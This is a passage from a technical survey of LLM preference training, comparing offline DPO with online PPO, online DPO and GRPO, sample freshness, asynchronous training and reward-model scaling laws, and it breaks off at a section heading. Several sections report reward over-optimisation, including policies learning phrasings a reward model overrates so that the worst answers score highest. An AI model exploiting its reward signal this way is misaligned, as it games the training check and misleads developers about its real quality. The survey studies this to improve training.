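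The Olmo 3 developers found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. They also extended reinforcement learning for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps, and the model kept improving at what the training rewarded. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1 per cent, and they stopped for lack of compute, not because scores had levelled off. But its score on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 after 750 steps and 69.1 after 2,300, back to its level before DPO.

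Meta changed the order of its training stages for Llama 4. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary, the new order was light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta's reason, as quoted on the web page *llama 4*, was that "SFT and DPO can over-constrain the model". A model that has settled into one way of answering produces less varied attempts, which gives online training fewer differences to learn from. A heavy offline stage could therefore be harmful even if the model scores well at the end of it, though the Olmo results suggest that this isn't a general rule.

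Several of the 2026 recipes in the survey replace a single reinforcement-learning stage with a newer form of on-policy distillation. The developers train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A general model then writes its own responses and learns from the relevant specialist as it does so. MiMo Flash v2 introduced this method in January, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra followed with more than ten specialists each. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 instead continued to use reinforcement learning in one or more stages.

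The survey lists no DPO stage for any of these six models, though its outlines are brief and a specialist model's training could include one. The general trend is towards training models on their own responses. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 3* gives a practitioner's reason, which is that SFT is a cheap foundation and a model learns much more from there through reinforcement learning. But much of this training uses problems with checkable answers or specialist models as teachers, so it is poor evidence about which method improves a model more when the set of human comparisons is fixed.

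### Gaps that remain after tuning

Poor tuning can't explain the gap in the most careful comparisons. Online training kept its lead in experiments by Swamy and colleagues, who had tuned offline DPO well, and by Tang and colleagues, who tried many more settings for offline training than for online.

Bad labels can't easily explain those gaps either, since the reward model learned from the same pairs as the offline policy. The source of the responses is a more likely explanation, because online DPO starting from the SFT policy barely outperformed offline DPO when that policy had also written the responses in the stored pairs. This supports the sceptics' emphasis on data, but the coverage account also gives this reason for the gaps.

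Geng, Pan, Djuhera and their colleagues all improved DPO by changing its data, but none of them trained a reward model on the improved pairs and ran PPO against it. Without that comparison, their results can't settle whether better data explains the gap. Cleaner labels should help a reward model too, so PPO might gain as much as DPO and the gap would stay the same.

Some of the best "offline" results also rely on responses from the model in training. OffSeeker's DPO pairs came from its own SFT model, with new judgements from a strong language model, and Llama 3's developers sampled new responses in every round. Pan and colleagues found that mixing in 10 per cent of data with rejected responses from the model itself raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20 per cent did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change raised the score by only about two points. These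 recipes avoid the computation needed to sample at every step, but part of their benefit still comes from the model's own responses, as it does in semi-online training, which renews the responses at intervals.

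## Whether fresh responses help when no new labels are collected

Even some of the best offline recipes use responses sampled from the model being trained. Suppose a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores these new responses, with no new human labels. The competing explanations predict different results. If offline training is limited by poor coverage, responses from the current policy should help a great deal. If a separate reward model scores responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, using it to label a large set of older responses should work almost as well as using fresh ones. If the problem is the DPO loss, changing the responses but keeping the loss should make little difference.

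In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several of these predictions, using T5X models that are small and old by current standards.

### Replaying an online run in a different order

The team used four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Offline and online training both used the IPO loss, and the team used a proxy model fitted to the same preference pairs to judge the online policy's responses. Online training outperformed offline training most clearly on summaries and helpfulness.

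To find out whether online training simply sees a wider range of responses, the team saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 pairs in each of 4,000 steps), with the proxy's labels. Training on the saved batches in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model, the loss and every batch are the same. The team then trained a new policy on the same pairs and labels in random order.

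Shuffling removed most of the advantage. The new policy was little better than one trained on the original pairs, even after the team tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$. The probable exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data brought offline training much closer to online training.

The shuffled data contain every good response that the online policy wrote during training, so a lack of good responses can't explain the gap. They also contain the proxy's judgements, so the lack of a separate judge can't explain it either. Shuffling removes only the match between each batch and the policy that trains on it. Early in the shuffled run, the policy trains on many responses that it would almost never write, and late in the run on many that it no longer writes. Coverage can still explain the result, but only if it means coverage of the responses the policy is likely to write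 at that point in training.

The match doesn't have to be exact. Performance stayed the same when the team shuffled the data slightly and dropped only with heavier shuffling. Missing one or two batches could change the learning curves drastically, but the results with light shuffling suggest that a different training path doesn't necessarily lead to a worse policy.

### Excellent responses with accurate labels

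Shuffling the data moved some weak responses from early in the online run to late in training, which might have hurt the results. The team therefore had the final online policy write both responses to every prompt, and the gold model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT policy, even after 20,000 steps, and did no better than training on the original pairs.

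The theory behind IPO predicts more. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the data. With unlimited pairs, and if $\mu$ gives every possible response some probability, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $P(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that wins half the time should gain a factor of about 55 over one that wins a tenth of the time. Tang and colleagues suspect that the prediction fails because a real policy effectively writes only a small part of all possible responses. The data then include excellent responses but very few of the mediocre ones that the SFT policy writes, so training has little direct effect on the mediocre ones.

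Pairing responses from early in online training, after 800 steps, with responses from the finished policy didn't help either. These pairs differed much more in quality than two responses from the same strong policy, which may be too similar to learn much from. Offline training did better when one response came from the SFT policy and the other from the 800-step policy. Even these pairs were not clearly better than the original ones, which were already close to what the SFT policy would produce because the team had fine-tuned that policy on both responses in every pair.

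Delta learning therefore seems to need both a difference in quality and at least one response that resembles what the model already writes. This may be why Pan and colleagues got better results when they mixed in rejected responses from the model itself.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

Policies trained online wrote better responses than those trained offline, but were worse at ranking responses. When used as classifiers on the stored pairs, the offline policies reached 60 to 70 per cent accuracy, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50 per cent. Accuracy also had little relation to win rate among the offline checkpoints.

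Both kinds of training used the same loss, so the difference must come from the pairs. When an online policy gets slightly better at ranking one batch, it also writes different responses, which change the next batch. It never has a fixed set of pairs to learn, and it keeps shifting probability towards responses that the proxy ranks higher. The stored chosen responses became less likely in every kind of run, most of all in the offline runs. These results support the view that the loss on stored pairs is a poor measure of writing quality. They also show that the same loss can improve writing when the pairs come from the current policy.

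The proxy ranked its training pairs with 70 to 90 per cent accuracy. On responses from the online run, it was generally more accurate than either kind of policy, though its accuracy fell as the online policy changed. This supports the view that a separate judge learns more from the same pairs than a policy does. But the comparison favours the proxy, which reads both responses together, while the implicit reward scores each one separately. The shuffled run also shows that a policy trained on the proxy's labels can still fall behind.

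None of the policies, including the online ones, ranked its own new responses significantly better than chance. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal policy would rank its own responses perfectly. All these runs therefore ended far from the ideal policy, and theorems that assume exact optimisation describe them poorly.

### Where the order matters less

When the team replaced IPO with SFT on the better of two responses, online training still had an advantage on two of the three datasets, but offline training on the online run's shuffled data now matched it at the same KL divergence. Coverage explains the gap well with this loss, because offline training catches up once it has the online run's responses, even in a different order.

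A likely reason is that SFT only raises the probability of good responses, which is useful at any point in training, while IPO also lowers the probability of rejected ones. If the policy has almost stopped writing a rejected response, lowering its probability further frees very little probability for better responses, and the update may disturb other responses that share the same parameters. If so, the problem comes from the combination of the loss and the source of the responses.

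On Chatbot Arena, offline SFT did about as well as online SFT, and slightly better at high KL. Tang and colleagues suggest that copying the preferred response may be enough for this dataset. Its answers come from many chatbots, and some were presumably much better than anything a 770-million-parameter model could write. Copying them would therefore help for longer than copying responses from a similar model.

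Larger policies also depended less on the order of the training data. The team trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and offline training on the shuffled data shrank considerably as the policies grew. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly. On Chatbot Arena, the two already performed similarly at 3 billion parameters.

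Current models are often much larger than 11 billion parameters, so order may matter less for them than it did in the original shuffling result. Coverage may explain more of the gap in large models, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate from confidently. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size wasn't the only difference.

### When good responses are rare

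Fresh responses should help most when the starting policy rarely writes good ones. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each round of training copies the better of two responses from the latest policy. After $k$ rounds, the policy matches the best of $2^k$ original responses, so the best response's probability is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{2^k}.$$

The probability of the best response takes ten rounds to exceed one half. If it starts at 1 in 4, two rounds are enough. A policy that never draws new responses stops improving after the first round in both cases, but it loses much more in the first case.

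*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on an artificial problem in which each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The best strings were unlikely under the starting policy with one reward function and among the most likely with the other. The team trained the policy on the best of several samples and varied how many samples it drew before each refresh. More frequent refreshes helped in both cases, but old samples did much more harm when the best strings were initially unlikely.

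The algorithm had access to the true reward in this problem, so the benefit of fresh samples can't come from a reward model that generalises better than a policy. Tajwar's team also kept the loss fixed and varied only the age of the samples. The result supports a version of the coverage account in which training needs good responses that the policy can already produce.

They found the same pattern with language models and a learned reward. When the true reward favoured the shortest possible response, which the starting policy rarely generated, PPO learned faster and produced shorter responses if it refreshed its samples after every update instead of every three or four. When the reward favoured responses of average length, about 203 tokens, the refresh rate made almost no difference. The refresh rate mattered most in a third test, where short responses were again best and most of the preference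 data had a different length distribution than the starting policy's responses.

In a more realistic test, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses to each prompt in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, and a gold reward model labelled them. Fresher samples again led to higher gold reward with two online methods. The same Pythia model was the starting policy, so the benefit didn't depend on replacing responses from unfamiliar models.

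The team also found a possible reason why contrastive losses become less effective as datasets grow. On the artificial problem with few prompts, IPO raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. With more prompts and the same network, it lowered the probability of both, and responses outside the data became more likely. This supports the view that the loss is the cause, but the experiment did not show that quality levelled off.

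However, contrastive losses worked well with fresh responses. In both tests where short responses were best, DPO on the policy's own samples converged faster and reached a better final policy than PPO or offline DPO. When average-length responses were best, all the methods performed similarly.

### One judge, several refresh rates

The results from Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback method are harder to interpret. In human evaluations, online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions about 66 per cent of the time. But a larger model judged the new responses, so some of the gain may come from the preference information it added.

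Changing the form of the judgements can improve results too. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used scores from the AI judge instead of choices between two responses. The judge's scores agreed with human judgements more often than its choices did, and weighted SFT based on the scores beat online AI feedback. Both methods trained on fresh responses, so freshness can't explain the improvement.

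A better test keeps the same judge and changes only how often the model writes new responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. The original model wrote all the responses in the offline run, while the latest model wrote them at every step in the fully online run. Semi-online runs updated the response-writing model at fixed intervals.

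The team ran a similar comparison on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o, and percentage accuracy on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
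| DPO, new responder every 100 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.9 |
| DPO, new responder every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, new responder every 5 steps | 58.5 | 49.8 | not run |
| DPO, new responder every step | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| Online GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

The chat results are the best evidence here that fresh responses help by themselves. With the same judge, loss and settings, online DPO scored 23 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 12 points higher on Arena-Hard. The offline run trained on the starting model's own responses, so unfamiliar data can't explain why it did worse.

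The gap may be unusually large because the team reused so few prompts. With 32 prompts per step, 1,500 steps make 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. Long offline runs often get worse, although the team limited this by choosing each run's best checkpoint on separate prompts. The judge had also learned from preference data outside the experiment. A reward model fitted to a small set of comparisons might become unreliable sooner as the policy changed, and fresh responses would then help less.

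The mathematics results are weaker evidence about freshness because the team also updated the reference policy in the online and semi-online DPO runs, but kept it fixed in the offline run. The online and semi-online policies could therefore move further from the starting model. The updates mattered because online DPO with a fixed reference sometimes collapsed into very short answers and lost accuracy.

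Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly despite having very different losses, so the loss seems to matter much less once the responses are fresh. In the mathematics runs, the chosen responses did not become much less likely, and adding an SFT term to keep their probability up did not help. Both findings are evidence against the idea that DPO's loss is a problem regardless of where the responses come from.

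Fresh responses improve only what the judge rewards, though. Online DPO on the chat prompts lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent.

Refreshing every ten steps worked almost as well as refreshing every step on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it lowered the score by about seven points when GPT-4o judged, but by less than one when an older version of GPT-4 did. The team found that refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable with the chat settings but worked well for mathematics. Some delay is therefore workable, but how much depends on the task and the settings.

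### How old the responses can be

Developers want to use slightly old responses because generating new ones is slow. If training must wait for every response in a batch, one long answer can leave many processors idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by generating the next responses while the model trains on earlier ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main difficulties are keeping training stable and preserving a useful learning signal.

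Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much performance drops when a policy trains on old responses. They trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model, and scored the results with a larger gold model. The policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates, trained on them, then generated more. Each run had 256 updates, so the policy generated new responses 256 times with $N=1$ and four times with $N=64$.

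PPO did best with $N=1$ and almost as well with $N=2$. After that, performance fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of $N$. At a given KL divergence, however, all the PPO runs had about the same win rate, so old responses slowed PPO down without worsening its trade-off between quality and KL. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, heavy shuffling did worsen that trade-off. A short delay therefore seems mainly to slow training, while training on badly matched responses throughout can also reduce quality.

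Online DPO tolerated old responses best. With $N=64$, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount, while PPO and SFT on the better of two responses lost much more. Tang's team found that SFT could use shuffled data as well as fresh data, which seems to conflict with this result, but they compared policies at the same KL, while Noukhovitch's team compared them after a fixed number of updates. SFT may need frequent new batches to make progress because each batch can at best teach it to match the better of two responses from the policy that generated them, whereas DPO can move further on each batch.

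Larger policies were again more tolerant of old responses. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with $N=64$ finished close to the best one. Making the reward model larger reduced over-optimisation but didn't make training more tolerant of old responses. This tolerance seems to depend more on how the policy learns than on how well the reward model scores responses.

In a larger test, a small delay did not visibly reduce performance. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot with online DPO, using either current responses or responses that were one step old. Each model had a win rate of 57.2 per cent against human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o, up from 31.8 per cent before this training. Training asynchronously, on the older responses, took 38 per cent less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6 per cent with asynchronous training and 52.2 per cent with synchronous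 training.

Developers can also train on each new batch more than once. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that, for the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter policies, two or three updates per batch raised the win rate for a given number of responses but moved the policies further from the reference. In tests by Tajwar and colleagues, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. SFT on the best samples improved with two updates, but reusing the samples too often made it worse.

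Later methods extend the tolerable delay by correcting for the age of the responses. A common correction multiplies each response's effect by an importance weight, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If the policies differ too much, a few responses receive enormous weights and dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this problem:

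$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If seven of eight responses have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 10, the effective sample size is only 2.7. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapse in this number reliably predicts noisier updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adjusts the baseline it subtracts from rewards. Training on mathematics and general reasoning stayed stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

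*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed to train on older responses equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while using fewer samples. Its results and those in *Stable Asynchrony* don't come from human comparisons, so the same delays may not be safe with a learned reward. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) includes preference training as well as mathematics and automated safety testing. Across these tasks, it reports high accuracy even with long delays, and better speed and performance than strong baselines such as online DPO.

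These methods weaken the claim that every update needs responses from the current policy. But they still have the model write new responses during training, so they are not evidence that a fixed dataset would do as well.

### Separating fresh responses from a separate judge

A cleaner experiment than the usual comparison of DPO with PPO would run DPO four times with the same human comparisons, prompts, starting policy, reference policy and number of updates. The first run would train on the human comparisons directly. The other three would differ as follows.

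| Run | Who writes the responses | What ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses, separate judge | The starting policy | A reward model fitted to the human comparisons |
| Fresh responses, separate judge | The current policy | The same reward model |
| Fresh responses, no separate judge | The current policy | The frozen implicit reward from the first run |

If a separate judge provides most of the benefit, the two runs that use the reward model should perform similarly, and much better than the run that uses the implicit reward. If freshness matters more, training on fresh responses should clearly outperform training on old ones with the same reward model. Fresh responses might then help even with the implicit reward as judge. With exact optimisation, that run would only recover the first run's policy, so any improvement would have to come from how training proceeds.

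Existing studies cover parts of this design. Swamy and colleagues found that training on a reward model's rankings of summaries from the starting policy produced better results than training directly on the human comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues showed, on different data, that refreshing the responses helps a lot when the judge stays the same. HyPO provides the closest evidence on fresh responses without a separate judge, but it uses them only to limit drift from the reference policy, not as training pairs.

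Running all four versions on datasets of several sizes would also help explain the plateaus. A separate judge's advantage should shrink as the implicit reward is trained on more comparisons. The advantage of fresh responses could last much longer, because adding labels to old responses doesn't make them more like what the policy now writes.

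## How far the reward model limits online training

Fresh responses can improve a policy only if the reward model scores them accurately, so extra comparisons help PPO mainly by making the reward model more accurate. Online training should therefore keep improving the policy as long as the reward model improves and the policy can benefit from it. Reward models do keep improving with more data, but slowly, and a better reward model often produces a policy that is barely better.

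### When the true reward peaks

A policy that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model eventually gets worse. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas for this. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward is then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ means a faster rise, and a larger $b$ means an earlier fall. The PPO formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

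To find PPO's peak, set the derivative, $a-b\log d-b$, to zero. The peak is at

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d^*)=b\,d^*.$$

With the illustrative values $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, and reward measured in standard deviations of the gold score, the gain peaks at 1.48 when $d=7.4$, a KL divergence of 55 nats. In the PPO experiments, making the reward model larger left $a$ almost unchanged and lowered $b$. The table shows how the gain changes if $b$ falls by a tenth.

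| KL divergence, nats | Gain with $b=0.20$ | Gain with $b=0.18$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| 106 | 1.38 | 1.86 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 1.74 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 1.22 |

The better reward model raises the peak by about a quarter and nearly doubles the divergence at which the peak occurs. But at 10 nats, the gains from the two reward models differ by only 6 per cent. If the formula is right, a short or tightly constrained PPO run will benefit little from a better reward model.

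Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of score then adds half a point of true reward on average, so quality still rises, only more slowly. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy changes. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training comparisons, and the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think such errors are mostly responsible for $b$.

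A stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their PPO experiments. The policy moved less, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Over-optimisation also occurs in both online and offline training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that the formula for over-optimisation in PPO also fits DPO's win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

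### What ten times as many comparisons adds

Training the reward model on more comparisons reduces over-optimisation, but only once there are enough of them. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Their average validation loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The team found no simple formula for the effect of data.

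Aouad and colleagues now propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, the number of comparisons. Their argument treats training as a search for the best response. Suppose every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ responses is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ better than average. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, of which only a share $p$ are possible answers to a given prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so no policy can expect to beat the best of about $2pM$. A KL budget of $K$ nats sets a separate limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much the developer knows about the rewards. Together, these give

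$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This limit applies to any method that uses the comparisons, including DPO and PPO. The team also prove that a suitable dataset and reward model can come within a constant factor of the limit.

The team trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the peak in average gold reward. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. At that size, $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, too close to $\sqrt{\log M}$ to tell them apart. For the two larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. It fitted slightly less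 well when noise had reversed a third of the labels, explaining about 95 per cent of the variation.

Under this law, gains never stop, but each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 0.41. The next tenfold increase adds 0.36, and the one after that, to a million, adds 0.32. On a linear axis, the curve looks much like a plateau. When the data grows from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons, the first 21,000 added provide half the gain.

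A developer could also cause a real plateau by accident by keeping the KL budget fixed while the dataset grows. According to the formula, ten times as much data supports a budget about 2.3 nats larger, so $K$ eventually becomes the smaller of the two limits, and further comparisons add nothing. The 2.3-nat figure shouldn't be used to set PPO's penalty, because PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

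The law may also help to explain the roughly constant gap that Swamy and colleagues found on summaries. Suppose offline training follows the same curve but needs four times as many comparisons to reach the same quality. Its shortfall in $\sqrt{\log M}$ would be 0.24 at 10,000 comparisons and 0.21 at 100,000. The gap would shrink by only a ninth while the data grew tenfold, so it would be very hard to distinguish from a constant one. Nobody has shown that DPO follows this curve.

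Three limitations make the law itself less certain. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, and used 600 comparisons per update. The smallest dataset therefore had two prompts and allowed one update, while the largest had 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates, so some of the improvement may come from the extra prompts or longer training. The theory also assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about similar responses, although generalising to such responses is most of what a reward model is for. Finally, the law comes from choosing among existing responses, not from training a policy.

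Other studies have also found that reward models keep improving with more data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that a reward model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons and, more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The fitted formula gives an accuracy of 72 per cent for 80,000 comparisons and 100 billion parameters. If its logarithms are natural, multiplying the number of comparisons by ten adds 3.5 percentage points, while multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 1.6. The formula didn't work for summaries, because accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

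In *WorldPM* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team scaled reward models much further, to as many as 72 billion parameters and about 15 million preferences from public forums. Test loss fell as a power law with more data and larger models, much as it does in pretraining. The models were also a better starting point for training on smaller human preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples. Adding them to Alibaba's own online training raised scores on its internal tests by 4 to 8 per cent. This suggests that a policy can benefit from very large amounts of preference data, although the forum preferences added information that the original comparisons lacked.

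Reward models have also improved without getting larger. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on choosing the right response out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1, while an earlier Skywork model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1, scored 73.1. The 3-billion-parameter version of V2 scored 74.7, slightly higher than the earlier model. The earlier model was therefore well short of what a network of its size could learn, though the scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from more data.

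### Better reward models, slightly better policies

PPO doesn't turn all of a reward model's improvement into better responses. Ivison and colleagues ran the clearest early test of this in 2024. When they trained with DPO and PPO on the same comparisons, PPO's lead ranged from 0.1 points with Anthropic's dialogues to 1.2 with both UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena votes. They then tried to increase the lead with better reward models, first by using 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, and separately by training on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets instead of UltraFeedback alone.

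The table compares the four reward models. The first two columns of scores come from direct tests of the reward models, on the original RewardBench and on picking the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. The last three give the results of PPO with each reward model, including the average over 11 benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
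|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

In the summarisation experiments, a small reward model almost matched a large one, but the larger UltraFeedback reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 selection. Yet it raised the average score after PPO by only 0.6 points, and most of that came from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Training the reward model on more comparisons made the resulting policy slightly worse at both reward model sizes, even though the 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score rose by almost 19 points.

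These results count against the simple idea that online training improves because its reward model improves. They don't refute it, because the added datasets included noisy votes from Stack Exchange and most of the PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback. The PPO runs may also have stayed too close to their starting point for a better reward model to matter much. Consistent with this, the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model worked well with a weaker KL penalty than the smaller one. However, training for longer raised scores on AlpacaEval but lowered them on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

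Extra prompts helped only when the reward model could score the answers accurately. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO on GSM8K's training questions raised test accuracy from 46 to 62 per cent. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, switching to mathematics prompts from outside UltraFeedback made results worse. A broader mixture with more mathematics and coding prompts didn't raise the overall average with any of the four reward models. In a later run on Llama 3 8B, the same mixture lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

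### More samples and more prompts

PPO levels off too. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies based on GLM-4 9B with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. They varied how many responses the policy wrote to each prompt during training. The SFT model averaged 50.7 over five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, and PPO gave these averages:

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
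|---|---:|---:|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Having the policy write four times as many responses added 0.7 points with the small reward model and almost nothing with the large one. The larger reward model with four responses did better than the smaller one with 16. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese, scores fell when the policy wrote 16 responses, and the smaller reward model gave better results. Hou and colleagues suspect the larger one had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

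Adding prompts gave similar results. The team collected more than 200,000, and as the policy trained on them, its scores on mathematics and programming rose quickly and then nearly stopped improving, while the reward it was training on kept rising. Reward models trained on more mathematics questions, however, kept getting better at picking correct solutions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. The plateau in policy training therefore came from optimising against a fixed reward model, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if the developer also improved that model with new comparisons.

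Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 per cent for one with 200 billion. A larger policy has less room to improve, and a small reward model may not score its best answers correctly. But the gain also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so a mismatch in size can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one from the same reward model, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

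Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a case in which more prompts did not improve a policy's score. Their team at ByteDance added five million prompts to an original million. A policy of about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on their tests after PPO, whether it was trained on the original million or all six million. In the larger run, scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

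For about 90 per cent of the new prompts, the policy's answer scored above 0.5, meaning that the reward model preferred it to a reference answer. But when the researchers read the answers, many were worse than the references. The policy had learned phrasings that the reward model overrated, and the worst cases had the highest scores.

The researchers then kept only the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of the new prompts. These were harder for the policy and gave it fewer chances to exploit the reward model. Training on them alongside the original million prompts continued to improve the policy after the baseline had levelled off. Keeping 20 or 50 per cent of the new prompts gave worse results. For a larger policy of about 150 billion parameters, the selected prompts and an early emphasis on mathematics and coding raised the overall human evaluation score from 64.4 to 67.6.

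How long training helped depended on the kind of reward:

| Source of the reward | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|
| Programs that check the answer, such as code tests | Throughout training |
| A reward model that compares the response with a known correct answer | Until about step 2,800 |
| A reward model without a known correct answer | Until about step 2,100 |

This is good evidence that the quality of the reward determines when online training stops helping. The comparison isn't perfect, because the three kinds of reward applied to different tasks, and a policy may simply take longer to learn programming. But high-scoring answers were often bad, which also points to reward quality as the cause. Shen and colleagues also note that PPO did only about as well as sampling five responses from the SFT model and picking the one the reward model scored highest, so PPO was far from making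 full use of its reward model even before scores fell.

Both studies added prompts or samples but no human comparisons. They show that a policy can't keep improving through computation alone, but they don't test whether DPO would have levelled off sooner as the number of comparisons grew.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

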